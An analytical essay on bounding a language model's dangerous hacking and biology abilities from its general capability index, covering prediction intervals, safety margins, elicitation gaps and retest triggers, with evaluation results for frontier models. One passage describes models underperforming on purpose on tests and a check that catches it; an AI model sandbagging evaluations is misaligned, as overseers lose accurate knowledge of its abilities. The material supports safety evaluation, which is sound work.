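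A third explanation is that the dominant factor mostly reflects model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues this from results on a public leaderboard of language models. Larger models do better on nearly everything, so a statistical method that doesn't account for size will produce one large factor that looks like ability. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several separate capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. It predicted performance on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than an existing method that doesn't separate size from capability.

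This matters particularly for updates, because post-training doesn't change a model's size. If most of the correlation comes from comparing small models with large ones, it is weak evidence about how a model's ability in biology changes when a developer trains the same model further on mathematics. The best data would be scores on general tests and in the hazardous domain, from before and after post-training, for many models of fixed size. Developers must have a lot of this data, but they rarely publish it.

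### Weak points in the number itself

Some systems can be dangerous with a low general index or none at all. AlphaGo played go better than any human and could do nothing else. ESMFold2 predicts protein structures far more accurately than GPT-6.2 does, but could not be tested on general knowledge or programming. Epoch gives a model a general index only if it has at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, which leaves out systems like these. Therefore, only a general-purpose model's ability in a domain can be inferred from its general capability. A general-purpose model can also use a specialised one as a tool, as Claude did when it designed proteins, and an index measured without that tool won't reflect what the two can do together.

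The index is least precise for the most capable models, which safety cases are usually about. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a rise from 50% to 50.5% means 0.2 more points of capability, but a rise from 99% to 99.5% means 7. A few wrongly marked questions could change a score by that half a percentage point. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were too easy to place Mythos Preview accurately, so the estimate had wide error bars. New, harder benchmarks help only gradually, because nearly all the scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve until some models do well. Ho and colleagues think this makes such tests look harder than they are.

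Developers can also train for the benchmarks, which makes the index overstate what their models can do. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. For an inability claim, an index that is too low is more worrying than one that is too high, which errs on the safe side. Many of the scores come from outside sources that used different prompts, tools and computing budgets, so a model that was badly set up for its tests may be more capable than its index suggests.

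The last difficulty is interpreting distances on the index's scale. Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test and says that, in theory, a ten-point jump should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the distances come from the logistic curve, which the researchers chose by convention. Other curves can fit the scores just as well and would space the models differently. The method also assumes that every benchmark follows the same curve apart from its position and steepness. And people design benchmarks to separate current models, so a change in test design can look like a change in how fast AI is improving.

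The choice of scale changes how progress looks, as time horizons (the length of task a model can complete) show. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, each equal step on their index multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year on the paper's original scale, which made their time horizons about 7.6 times as long each year. Steady progress on the index is therefore exponential growth in task length, and neither scale measures danger. The order of the models is much more dependable than the size of the gaps between them, since the essay finds a correlation of about 0.97 between the index and a simple ranking. A higher index is therefore fairly good evidence that a model is more capable, but the size of the gap is much weaker evidence of how much more it could do in a particular domain.

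## Setting a bound on domain ability from general capability

A developer who knows a new model's capability index can look up how earlier models with similar indexes did on the proxy tasks for a domain. If they all failed clearly, the new model will probably fail too, unless something sets it apart from them. Written out for a safety case, the argument has four premises:

1. Past models below a certain index failed the domain's proxy tasks.
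2. The developer knows how widely models scatter around the relation between the index and the proxy-task score.
3. The new model lies below that index by more than the scatter.
4. Nobody has specialised the new model for the domain.

It follows, with a stated chance of error, that the new model would fail the proxy tasks, meaning it would score below a level of concern that the developer set in advance. The argument replaces only the claim about the model's score, so the developer still has to show that a model that fails the proxy tasks couldn't cause the harm.

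### Why the average trend is not enough

It is easy to confuse how well a developer knows the average model with how well they can predict the next one. If n past models have a standard deviation of s around the average, then:

uncertainty about the average = s ÷ √n

uncertainty about one new model = s × √(1 + 1/n)

With 100 models and a standard deviation of 4 index points, the average is known to within about 0.4 points, but the uncertainty about a new model is still about 4 points. More data can shrink the uncertainty about the average almost to zero but will hardly change the uncertainty about a new model. A safety case is about one model, so it needs the wider range, called a prediction interval.

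Epoch AI publishes curves showing the expected benchmark score at each value of its capability index, and warns that the 90% band around each curve covers only the expected score, so individual models can fall outside it. Three models in the same data have an index of 138.6, but on a set of competition mathematics problems Claude Opus 4.1 scored 40%, o3-mini 64% and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash 73%. The index is based partly on those problems, so scores may well vary more among models with the same index in a hazardous domain it doesn't cover.

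### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are made up. A suite of proxy tasks has a slope of 0.15 per index point and a difficulty of 170, and the developer sets the level of concern at a score of 10%. By the index formula, a typical model reaches that score at:

170 − ln(9) ÷ 0.15 = 155.4

Models scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 4 index points, so a model at 150 might easily do as well on the suite as a typical model at 154. Only models that do better than expected are a worry, which makes this a one-sided calculation. In a normal distribution, 5% of cases lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average. The bound is therefore:

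155.4 − 1.645 × 4 = 148.8

A typical model with an index of 148.8 would score 4%, but one in twenty such models would reach 10%. The developer's model has an index of 141 and passes. The developer then trains it further, only on mathematics and code, and its index rises to 146.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Index | 141 | 146 |
| Expected score on the suite | 1.3% | 2.7% |
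| Distance below the bound | 7.8 points | 2.8 points |
| Chance that the model has reached 10% | about 1 in 6,000 | about 1 in 100 |

The updated model still passes, but its distance from the bound has shrunk by nearly two thirds. An inventory of the new training data would not reveal this, because none of the data comes from the domain. The chances in the last row assume a normal distribution even far from the average, where there is little data, so "1 in 6,000" means only "very unlikely". A careful developer would also stop some way short of 148.8 to allow for measurement error.

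The calculation assumes that the curve and the scatter are known accurately. If they were estimated from only ten past models, the developer would need a multiplier larger than 1.645, and the bound would fall to about 147.7, even before accounting for uncertainty in the slope.

### A real update of the same kind

In July 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, an upgrade to Claude Opus 4.8. According to its system card, the company did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks, and any skill at them likely comes from general improvement. On a test of turning Firefox flaws into working exploits, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 22 of 250 attempts (8.8%) and Opus 5 in 131 (52.4%). A reviewer who assumed Opus 5 would do no better than Opus 4.8, because its training included no deliberate security work, would have underestimated its success rate by a factor of about six.

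The same document also shows that models with similar index scores can differ widely on a single task. On Anthropic's version of the index, Opus 5 is at 162.1 and Claude Mythos 5 at 161.3, yet Mythos 5 produced working exploits in 221 of the 250 attempts (88.4%). If the Firefox test had the invented suite's slope of 0.15, the gap in exploit rates would correspond to about 13 index points, twice what the example allows for. Error in the indexes may explain some of this, since each has a 95% interval of roughly four or five points either way, but training may explain more. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents Opus 5's weaker exploit development as the intended result of not training it directly on offensive tasks. That would explain the gap only if Mythos 5 had more of that training.

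On the AI Security Institute's simulated networks, the two models performed about equally. So the scatter depends on which proxy tasks are used, and a developer has to measure it separately for each suite.

Anthropic left out expert red-teaming and trials with human participants in biology because it judged that Opus 5 does not exceed Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was not clearly ahead on either the index or the automated biology tests. The ranking came largely from a small trial in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a protein-design campaign. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. One run of an early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 and the other none, because the model kept getting stuck checking its own work. The trial is weak evidence of what Opus 5 can't do, since it had only three runs and a better prompt might fix that sort of failure.

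### Forecasts from general scores and computing power

Researchers have tested the relation behind premise 1 by predicting newer models' performance from that of older ones. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) used only models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, and identified programming ability as the main driver. It also found that some abilities that seem to appear suddenly follow a smooth S-shaped curve, which researchers can fit from small models alone.

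Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared several predictors on 38 models and six ordinary benchmarks. They fitted each curve to older models and measured its typical error on newer ones:

| Predictor | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| General factor (the first component of the other benchmarks' scores) | 6.8 |
| Chatbot Arena rating (people choose the better of two answers) | 8.0 |
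| Computing used in pretraining | 10.2 |
| Release date | 14.6 |

General capability scores predict domain scores better than computing power does, which Clymer and colleagues had proposed as the basis for such forecasts. The computing figure also leaves out post-training, so it wouldn't change after the kind of update that matters here. A forecast error of seven points is tolerable when the expected score is 50% but could be serious when the level of concern is 10%.

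Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, by predicting the Chatbot Arena rating from the date and the Cybench score from the rating. For January 2026 they expected 55% with a simple setup and 66% with the best public ones. TakeoverBench, a site that collects such results, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 55% already in September 2025. *Cybench*, a page of notes on Anthropic's tests, gives first-attempt scores of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, and 100% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran only 35 of the challenges, so the comparison is inexact, but the forecast was much too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that it might be too low because their method ignored gains from extra computing at answer time.

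The developer measures the new model's general capability index directly, so the bound doesn't require predicting general capability from date. That prediction may have caused most of the error, but these scores can't show how much came from it and how much came from predicting hacking ability from general capability, which the bound does require.

Premise 1 is also open to broader doubts. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says it is unclear whether milder abilities always precede and predict dangerous ones. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. The bound has the same weakness because its scores for past models come from those tests.

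### Where the bound breaks, and what would repair it

A model trained for one field can be far better at it than its general capability index suggests. In Epoch AI's data, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small programming model, and Llama 2-13B, a general one, have nearly equal indexes (104 and 105), but they score 66% and 34% on a test of school mathematics. The solution is to exclude such specialised models from the argument and test them directly. If users can fine-tune the model themselves, the developer also has to assume that someone will specialise it. In that case, the past scores should come from models that testers had fine-tuned on the domain, so that the curve describes specialised models.

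A second, domain-specific index helps catch undeclared specialisation. If the new model's domain index exceeds its general index by a wider margin than in past models, the developer stops using the bound. This requires some testing in the domain, but a few automated benchmarks are much cheaper than a full proxy suite with human participants. Epoch AI's cyber index could serve for hacking, but a suitable index for biology is harder to find. Jin and colleagues complain that existing tests of dangerous capabilities are tied to one company, cover one capability, or can't be combined into a single profile.

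In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) offer a finer alternative to two indexes. They rate both tasks and models on 18 scales, including logical reasoning and several kinds of knowledge. If a task demands level 4 on some scale and the model is at level 2, they predict failure. Across 15 models, knowledge ratings depended mostly on model size, while models trained to reason step by step gained in logical and quantitative reasoning. A developer who has just trained a model on mathematics and code could use such ratings to find the proxy tasks most at risk, which are those that past models failed for lack of reasoning.

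**Sudden jumps.** Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking. The general index rose 20 points in the 14 months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so seven months corresponds to about 10 points, which is more than the invented bound's 6.6. This overstates the problem somewhat, because the model's general capability was also ahead of trend, which would have raised the bound.

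Tests with partial credit give earlier warning. ExploitBench divides the work of attacking a browser component into 16 steps. Anthropic ran it on four models, with and without a prompt urging the model to keep trying. The table gives the average number of steps with the prompt and the complete exploits from both versions together:

| Model | Average steps reached, out of 16 | Complete exploits in 410 attempts |
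|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.6 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.1 | 99 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 10.8 | 132 |

The step counts show that Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 could already do about a third of the work, though the two look almost equally harmless when only complete exploits are counted. The counts still nearly double from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, so partial credit makes the jump smaller but doesn't remove it. Developers should also test versions saved during training, when a jump may show up before the model is released. The tests must be hard enough to tell strong models apart. Epoch AI found that scores on several benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were too close to the maximum to show the difference between the two models.

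If testers didn't get the best out of earlier models, for example because of poor tools, the curve will show failure at indexes where models could have succeeded, and the bound will be too high. Pimpale and colleagues got 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple setup, while the best public setup got 62.2% from the same model. At a slope of 0.15, that difference equals 8 index points, enough to use up the whole allowance for scatter. In hacking, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex had an even chance of completing tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. The task length rose to 10.5 hours when testers reran its failures with a budget of 10 million tokens, though some of the gain must come from having a second try.

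The number of attempts also matters. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of Cybench challenges when given ten attempts at each. The developer therefore has to retest the past models with the best current tools and the same number of attempts and budget as the new model, rather than rely on old published scores.

**Extrapolation.** Suppose that no model above 145 has taken the invented suite. All the scores are then below about 3%, and a steeper curve, with a slope of 0.25 and a difficulty of 160, fits them nearly as well. Its expected score at 145 is still 2.3%, and at 141 it is 0.9% instead of 1.3%. No realistic suite has enough tasks to distinguish the two curves. Yet on the steeper curve, models reach 10% at 151.2, which lowers the bound to 144.6, so the updated model fails because its 146 is above the bound.

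The developer should therefore use the bound only when the data include models on both sides of the level of concern. This mostly restricts it to models behind the frontier, such as a company's smaller or cheaper ones. A model more capable than any tested on the suite has to be tested directly. Easier versions of the proxy tasks can help estimate the lower part of the curve, but not the upper part.

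**Choice of benchmarks.** A developer making this argument wants a low index, whereas companies usually want high scores. It could choose tests the model happens to be bad at, or run the tests on a small budget. To prevent this, the developer can fix the list of benchmarks before training and have an outside body run them. It can also show how much the index changes when some benchmarks are left out, as Anthropic does by recalculating its index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the tests.

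If training for the benchmarks inflated a past model's index, the curve will make it look as though quite capable models fail the proxy tasks. Models that anyone can download show a faint sign of this. Epoch AI puts them four months behind the best closed models in general capability, on average since January 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two recent ones four to seven months behind in hacking. But they may just be worse at hacking than at other things. Either way, the developer should check whether leaving such models out changes the curve, and should prefer past models from the same family as the new one.

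The model might also do badly on purpose. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes a check that examiners use on students. A test-taker who misses easy questions but gets hard ones right has probably cheated or stopped trying. The check caught at least 80% of cases in which models were instructed to underperform selectively. A model that did slightly worse on everything would be harder to catch, because its answers would look like those of a weaker model.

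### Does training data come back through the fourth premise?

A critic can object that premise 4 brings back the claim about training data that the bound was supposed to replace. To show that nobody specialised the model, the developer will presumably say that the training data contained little from the domain, and an outsider can't check that any better than before.

Information about training data should only ever reduce confidence in the bound. Evidence of heavy training in the domain is a reason to distrust it, since such training can raise ability far above what the index predicts. A lack of such evidence does not justify a lower estimate, so the estimated ability stays where the index puts it, with the full allowance for scatter.

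| What the inventory of training data shows | Data-absence argument | Bound argument |
|---|---|---|
| Much material from the domain | The claim lapses | The bound no longer applies, and the developer tests the model directly |
| No material from the domain | The developer clears the model | Nothing changes, and the index still has to be below the bound |

This works because premise 4 requires only that the new model be no more specialised than the models behind the curve, not that its training data be free of domain material. The past models were general-purpose systems whose developers trained them on many subjects, probably including some biology and some security work, so the scatter already includes the effect of differences in their training data. The main evidence that the new model is no more specialised is its domain index, which is based on performance.

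The objection still has some force, because a developer could train a model heavily in a part of the domain that the second index doesn't cover, not disclose it, and pass. An inventory couldn't rule this out, and a statistical allowance based on ordinary models wouldn't cover it. But the model would also need an index below the bound and unremarkable scores on the domain tests. Under the data-absence argument, the same concealment would be enough to clear a model, however capable it was in general.

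## How much margin to leave

The bound of 148.8 in the invented example already covers prediction error, the ordinary scatter of models around the curve. But it assumes that testers got the best out of the models they tested, and that the new model will stay as capable as it was on the day they measured it. A careful developer allows for being wrong about both by stopping some distance short of the bound. This distance is the margin, and it sets a limit on the index:

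highest permitted index = bound − elicitation allowance − growth rate × time to next test

The elicitation allowance covers the elicitation gap, the difference between what testers got a model to do and what others could later get it to do. The growth term covers gains before the next test, for example from better tools, cheaper computing or small updates.

Suppose the developer allows 3 points for elicitation, expects growth of 1 point a month and plans to test again in three months. The limit is then:

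148.8 − 3 − 1 × 3 = 142.8

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Index | 141 | 146 |
| Position | 1.8 points below the limit | 3.2 points above the limit, 2.8 below the bound |
| Inability claim | Stands | Suspended |
| Chance of reaching the 10% level of concern if elicitation and growth take up all 6 points | about 1 in 50 | about 1 in 5 |

Suspending the claim means the developer stops relying on it until someone has run the proxy tasks on the updated model. The model may well fail them, and if it does, the developer can make the claim again with better evidence.

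The formula also determines when the claim expires. After the developer subtracts the elicitation allowance, the original model is 4.8 points below the bound, so at 1 point a month the claim lasts 4.8 months. For the updated model, the elicitation allowance alone lowers the limit to 145.8, which is already below 146, so the claim would fail however often the developer tested the model.

### When to add the allowances in full

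Engineers often combine independent errors by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root. This gives a smaller total than plain addition because independent errors seldom all reach their worst values together. A developer might want to combine the two allowances this way, so that allowances of 3 and 3 would total 4.2 instead of 6.

Pooling the whole allowances would be a mistake, because they mostly cover gains that the developer expects, and expected gains add up. Only the uncertainty about their size can be pooled. Suppose each 3-point allowance consists of 2 points of expected gain and 1 point in reserve for uncertainty. The pooled margin is then 2 + 2 + √(1² + 1²) ≈ 5.4 points, and the limit rises to 143.4. This margin is 0.6 points smaller than the sum of the two allowances, and it is valid only if the two reserves are independent.

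In hacking, the elicitation gap and the rate of growth are probably linked. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on hacking exercises with different token budgets, which limit how much text a model can read and write while working on a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones. For models released over the past year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. A developer who tests on a small budget will therefore underestimate both the gap and the growth rate, so it should add the two allowances in full.

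### Measuring the elicitation gap

The same experiments show how large the gap can be. AISI measures hacking ability by time horizon, here the length of task a model has an 80% chance of completing. At the current frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

To use this in the formula, a developer has to convert it into index points. Ho and colleagues' figure of 7.6-fold annual growth in time horizons is nearly three doublings a year, and Epoch AI's index rose 20 points in 14 months, which suggests about 6 index points per doubling. The conversion is rough because it mixes two data sets and relies mostly on software tasks, but it is good enough to show the scale of the problem. Going from 2 hours to 14 is 2.8 doublings, or about 17 points.

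AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. On the invented suite, with its slope of 0.15, that rise equals 14 points, close to the earlier figure of 17. AISI offers those percentages as an illustration, so they don't independently confirm the 17.

An allowance of 3 points would therefore be far too small for a developer who had tested a model's hacking ability on a small budget. Raising the budget is a better remedy than raising the allowance. On AISI's exercises, the average attempt with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. At that average, ten attempts at each of a hundred tasks would cost about $10,000, which is little for a company that trains frontier models. If the tester keeps raising the budget until the score stops rising, the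 allowance has to cover only what a better prompt, better tools or fine-tuning might add.

Even those can add a lot. On SWE-bench Verified, the best public setup beat a simple one by 8 points at the same slope, and that difference was mostly of this kind. A developer can estimate its own allowance by checking how much more capability people have since got out of models it tested a year ago.

The allowance should also differ between domains. About 8% of AISI's hacking tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, but on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that more computing helps most where a model can check its own work, as it can by running an exploit. A model answering questions about laboratory technique has no such check, so extra computing may add less there, unless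 the model can run biological design software or get results back from a laboratory.

### Measuring growth

AISI's doubling times are the most useful public figures on growth in hacking ability. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the time horizon doubled every 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute had revised this to 4.7 months by February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

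Leaving out any one model moves the 4.7-month figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Other groups have found similar doubling times. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives the firm Lyptus Research's estimate of 5.7 months since 2024, and figures from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, imply 4.2 months for software tasks.

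Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. The growth rate is therefore least certain for the newest models, for which a developer most needs it.

With 6 index points per doubling and the same 3 points for elicitation, the choice of doubling time changes the limit as follows:

| Doubling time | Growth per month | Allowance for three months | Limit |
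|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 0.8 points | 2.3 points | 143.5 |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 1.3 points | 3.8 points | 142.0 |
| 2.9 months (the February trend made 60% steeper) | 2.1 points | 6.2 points | 139.6 |

The last row is a guess at the trend with a large token budget. If that guess is right, even the original model, at 141, would be over the limit.

These rates describe a succession of new models. A model that nobody retrains improves only as people find better ways to use it. That improvement is probably slower, so the table is too strict for such a model. The table fits better where a company keeps updating the model behind the same product name. AISI, for example, saw a large gain between two versions of Mythos Preview.

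The time to the next test hardly matters for a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the model if it fails. Goemans and colleagues make this point in their cyber template and ask for more foresight in such cases. The formula's growth term has to cover the whole period in which people might use the model. Two years of growth at 1 point a month takes 24 points off the bound and leaves a limit of 121.8.

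### A jump too large for the margin

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reported a much sharper change than any of these trends would suggest. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that AISI built over five months with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, it has strong defences and no planted way in. A model starts with no login credentials and has to recover a scrambled form of an administrator's password from the research department's systems.

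| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test. According to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, AISI had been raising its forecasts all year, and progress still exceeded them.

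Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) details several limitations of the test. A router error let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly in the simulation. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

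AISI also switched off the models' own safeguards. That limits what we can conclude about the public versions, but it is the right condition for testing an inability claim. Most of the other limitations concern how closely the simulation resembles a real network, and they do much less to explain why one model always failed on it and its successors always succeeded.

To estimate the margin that would have covered the change, suppose GPT-5.6 Sol also had twelve tries. If it failed all twelve, its true success rate could plausibly have been as high as 22%. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its tries, but its true rate could plausibly be as low as 78%. At a slope of 0.15, going from 22% to 78% takes a gain of 17 points in general capability, nearly three times the invented margin. The real slope is probably steeper for a test with so many steps, so 17 points may be too high.

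The same change looks smaller on a set of separate challenges. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tested the model with OpenAI, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%). At the same slope, that is a rise of about 8 points, which is still more than the 6-point margin.

A developer could raise the margin to 8 points, or to 17, but neither number is well supported, since the next jump could be larger. The formula was never meant to extend a claim from one model to its successor. GPT-6 Astra would have had its own index, and the margin would have had to cover only the part of the jump that the index didn't show. No earlier model had solved Zero Energy, so the bound could not have been used here anyway, and only a direct test could have settled the question.

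### Margins in existing rules and decisions

Published safety frameworks rarely put a number on the margin. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds, which also allow for elicitation improvements that people keep secret. These thresholds apply a margin to the score, not to the index. In the invented example, lowering the level of concern from 10% to about 4% has the same effect as subtracting 6 index points. A developer who did both for the same reason would be counting the uncertainty twice.

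The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary and helps companies show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a serious risk is acceptable. The margin must account for possible improvements in capability after the assessment, under-elicitation, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. These correspond closely to growth, the elicitation gap and prediction error. The code also mentions safeguards that might fail, which matters for arguments from control but not for arguments from inability. It gives no number or formula, so two companies could both comply with very different margins.

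Past forecasting accuracy deserves more attention than it usually gets. AISI's forecasts for hacking were too low several times in a row, and Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for Cybench was also too low. A developer whose forecasts have also been too low should raise the growth rate it assumes by the typical size of the miss, rather than just refit the trend and trust it again.

Companies have mostly dealt with uncertainty by precautionary classification, which means treating a model as dangerous when they can't rule out that it is. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, a stricter set of safeguards against theft of the model and misuse for weapons. The company had not established that the model had the ability those protections are meant for, but it could not rule this out the way it had for earlier models. Two months later OpenAI followed the same reasoning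 when it treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology without definitive evidence.

OpenAI did this again in 2026 at a higher level. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity but below Critical. Critical means, among other things, that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. AISI later said that its Zero Energy results supported a Critical rating for both Astra models, so the precaution appears to have been justified.

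Precautionary classification rightly counts doubt against the claim that a model can't do something. But the company judges how much doubt is enough, and an outsider can't tell whether it would have acted one model earlier or later. A numerical limit announced before training would let outsiders check this, even if the number were crude.

### What a margin costs

One objection to margins is that they hold back harmless models. In the invented example, a model at 146 has only about a 1 in 100 chance of having reached the level of concern. If a hundred developers had such models, the limit would suspend all hundred of their claims, even though about ninety-nine would be true today. The delay also hurts people who would have used the models, including defenders who use them to find and fix security flaws.

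This objection isn't strong, because crossing the limit only requires the developer to test the model and doesn't by itself prevent release. Twelve runs of Zero Energy at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost come to about $2,000. The developer can also shrink the margin by spending more on elicitation or by testing more often. Each month cut from the time between tests raises the limit by a point.

The reply is weaker where good tests don't exist yet. Zero Energy took five months to build, and biology trials with human participants are slow and expensive. A small company might reasonably complain that it can't afford them. Outside bodies such as AISI could build the tests once and share them, but until they do, a wide margin in biology will sometimes delay a model that was never dangerous. Whether such a delay is justified depends on how bad the harm would be. It seems clearly justified for help with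 a biological weapon, but probably not for minor fraud.

If a direct test shows that the model can do the proxy tasks, no margin is left to adjust, and the developer has to give up the inability claim. The safety case then depends on safeguards. In its account of preparing Astra for release, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. An argument from safeguards needs its own evidence, because 8.5% of the attempts still got through and an attacker can try more than once.

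A developer who publishes a model for download can't fall back on safeguards in this way, since users can remove them. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre expects open models with hacking skills comparable to Astra's to appear in 2027.

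## Testing again after every update that raises capability

In the invented example, the developer learned that its model had crossed the limit only because it measured the capability index again after the update. A company therefore needs to set a rule in advance for when to test again. It also has to decide how hard its testers must try and how many failures are enough.

### What should set off a new test

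Developers can tie retesting to training compute, the calendar, measured capability, or changes in what a model has to work with. Each of these triggers misses something:

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| More computing used in training | Larger training runs | Better algorithms, better tools |
| Time since the last test | Slow gains, including those made by outsiders | A large update just after a test |
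| A rise in the capability index | General gains, whatever subject the training covered | Specialised training, and tools that the benchmarks didn't use |
| New tools or a larger computing budget | Gains without retraining | Gains from retraining |

Computing power is easy to measure, but Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that better algorithms or improvements made after training could produce dangerous abilities without any increase in it. An early version of Anthropic's safety policy included a buffer under which test results were supposed to stay valid through a sixfold increase in scale. In an October 2024 entry in its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) concedes that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer. Its techniques also couldn't predict a buffer with confidence.

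OpenAI has proposed a different measure, perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next token in text held back from its training. Lower is better. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the logarithm of perplexity on the company's main test set was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests using perplexity alongside other evaluations to set industry-wide thresholds. Someone at METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), considers perplexity a better guide than computing power alone, because developers are also learning to get more out of the same amount of computing.

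Perplexity is a general measure, like the capability index, but it is a poor trigger for retesting after post-training updates because it mainly tracks pretraining. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, lists this among its limits. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a round of reinforcement learning on mathematics might not trigger a retest. Perplexity also doesn't show which abilities to expect. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that strong hacking and mathematical abilities would appear once perplexity fell below 0.8.

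Testing on a fixed schedule catches changes outside the company, such as a stranger publishing better software for running the model, but it is too slow for a large update. The update in the invented example added 5 index points at once, as much as the developer had assumed for five months of ordinary growth.

A rise in the index is the best single trigger for retesting a model after post-training updates, provided the developer compares the new version with the last one it tested fully. If the rule called for a test only after a 2-point rise over the previous version, five updates that added 1 point each would never trigger a test, although the model would have gained 5 points since its last full test. Anthropic's index has a margin of error of four or five points either way, so a careful developer would compare the upper end of its estimate with the limit.

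The index won't show a gain in capability if the developer measures it with last year's tools while users have this year's. AISI lengthened models' hacking time horizon sevenfold just by giving them more tokens, so a new tool or a larger token budget should itself count as an update. A new kind of ability should also count. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on testing practice from an association of large AI developers, notes that computer use or extended reasoning may need separate assessment even if the model looks weaker on traditional benchmarks.

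Under a workable rule that combines these triggers, the developer measures the index again after every update that raises capability, including a change of tools or budget. If the index is below the limit, the claim stands until its expiry date. If the index is above the limit, the developer suspends the claim until the model has failed the proxy tasks in every domain where the developer says it is incapable.

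### What the current rules require

Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with capability evaluations for each model in scope. Between reports, it must publish an analysis whenever it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model used only internally, it must publish within 30 days of determining that the risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those it has already analysed.

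This trigger depends on general capability, not on the subject of the training. But the main text doesn't quantify "significantly", and the trigger requires an analysis, which could rely on old tests alone. The listed risks are chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment and automated research, but not hacking, where Claude Mythos Preview improved most. Timing is also a concern, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its misalignment analysis that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

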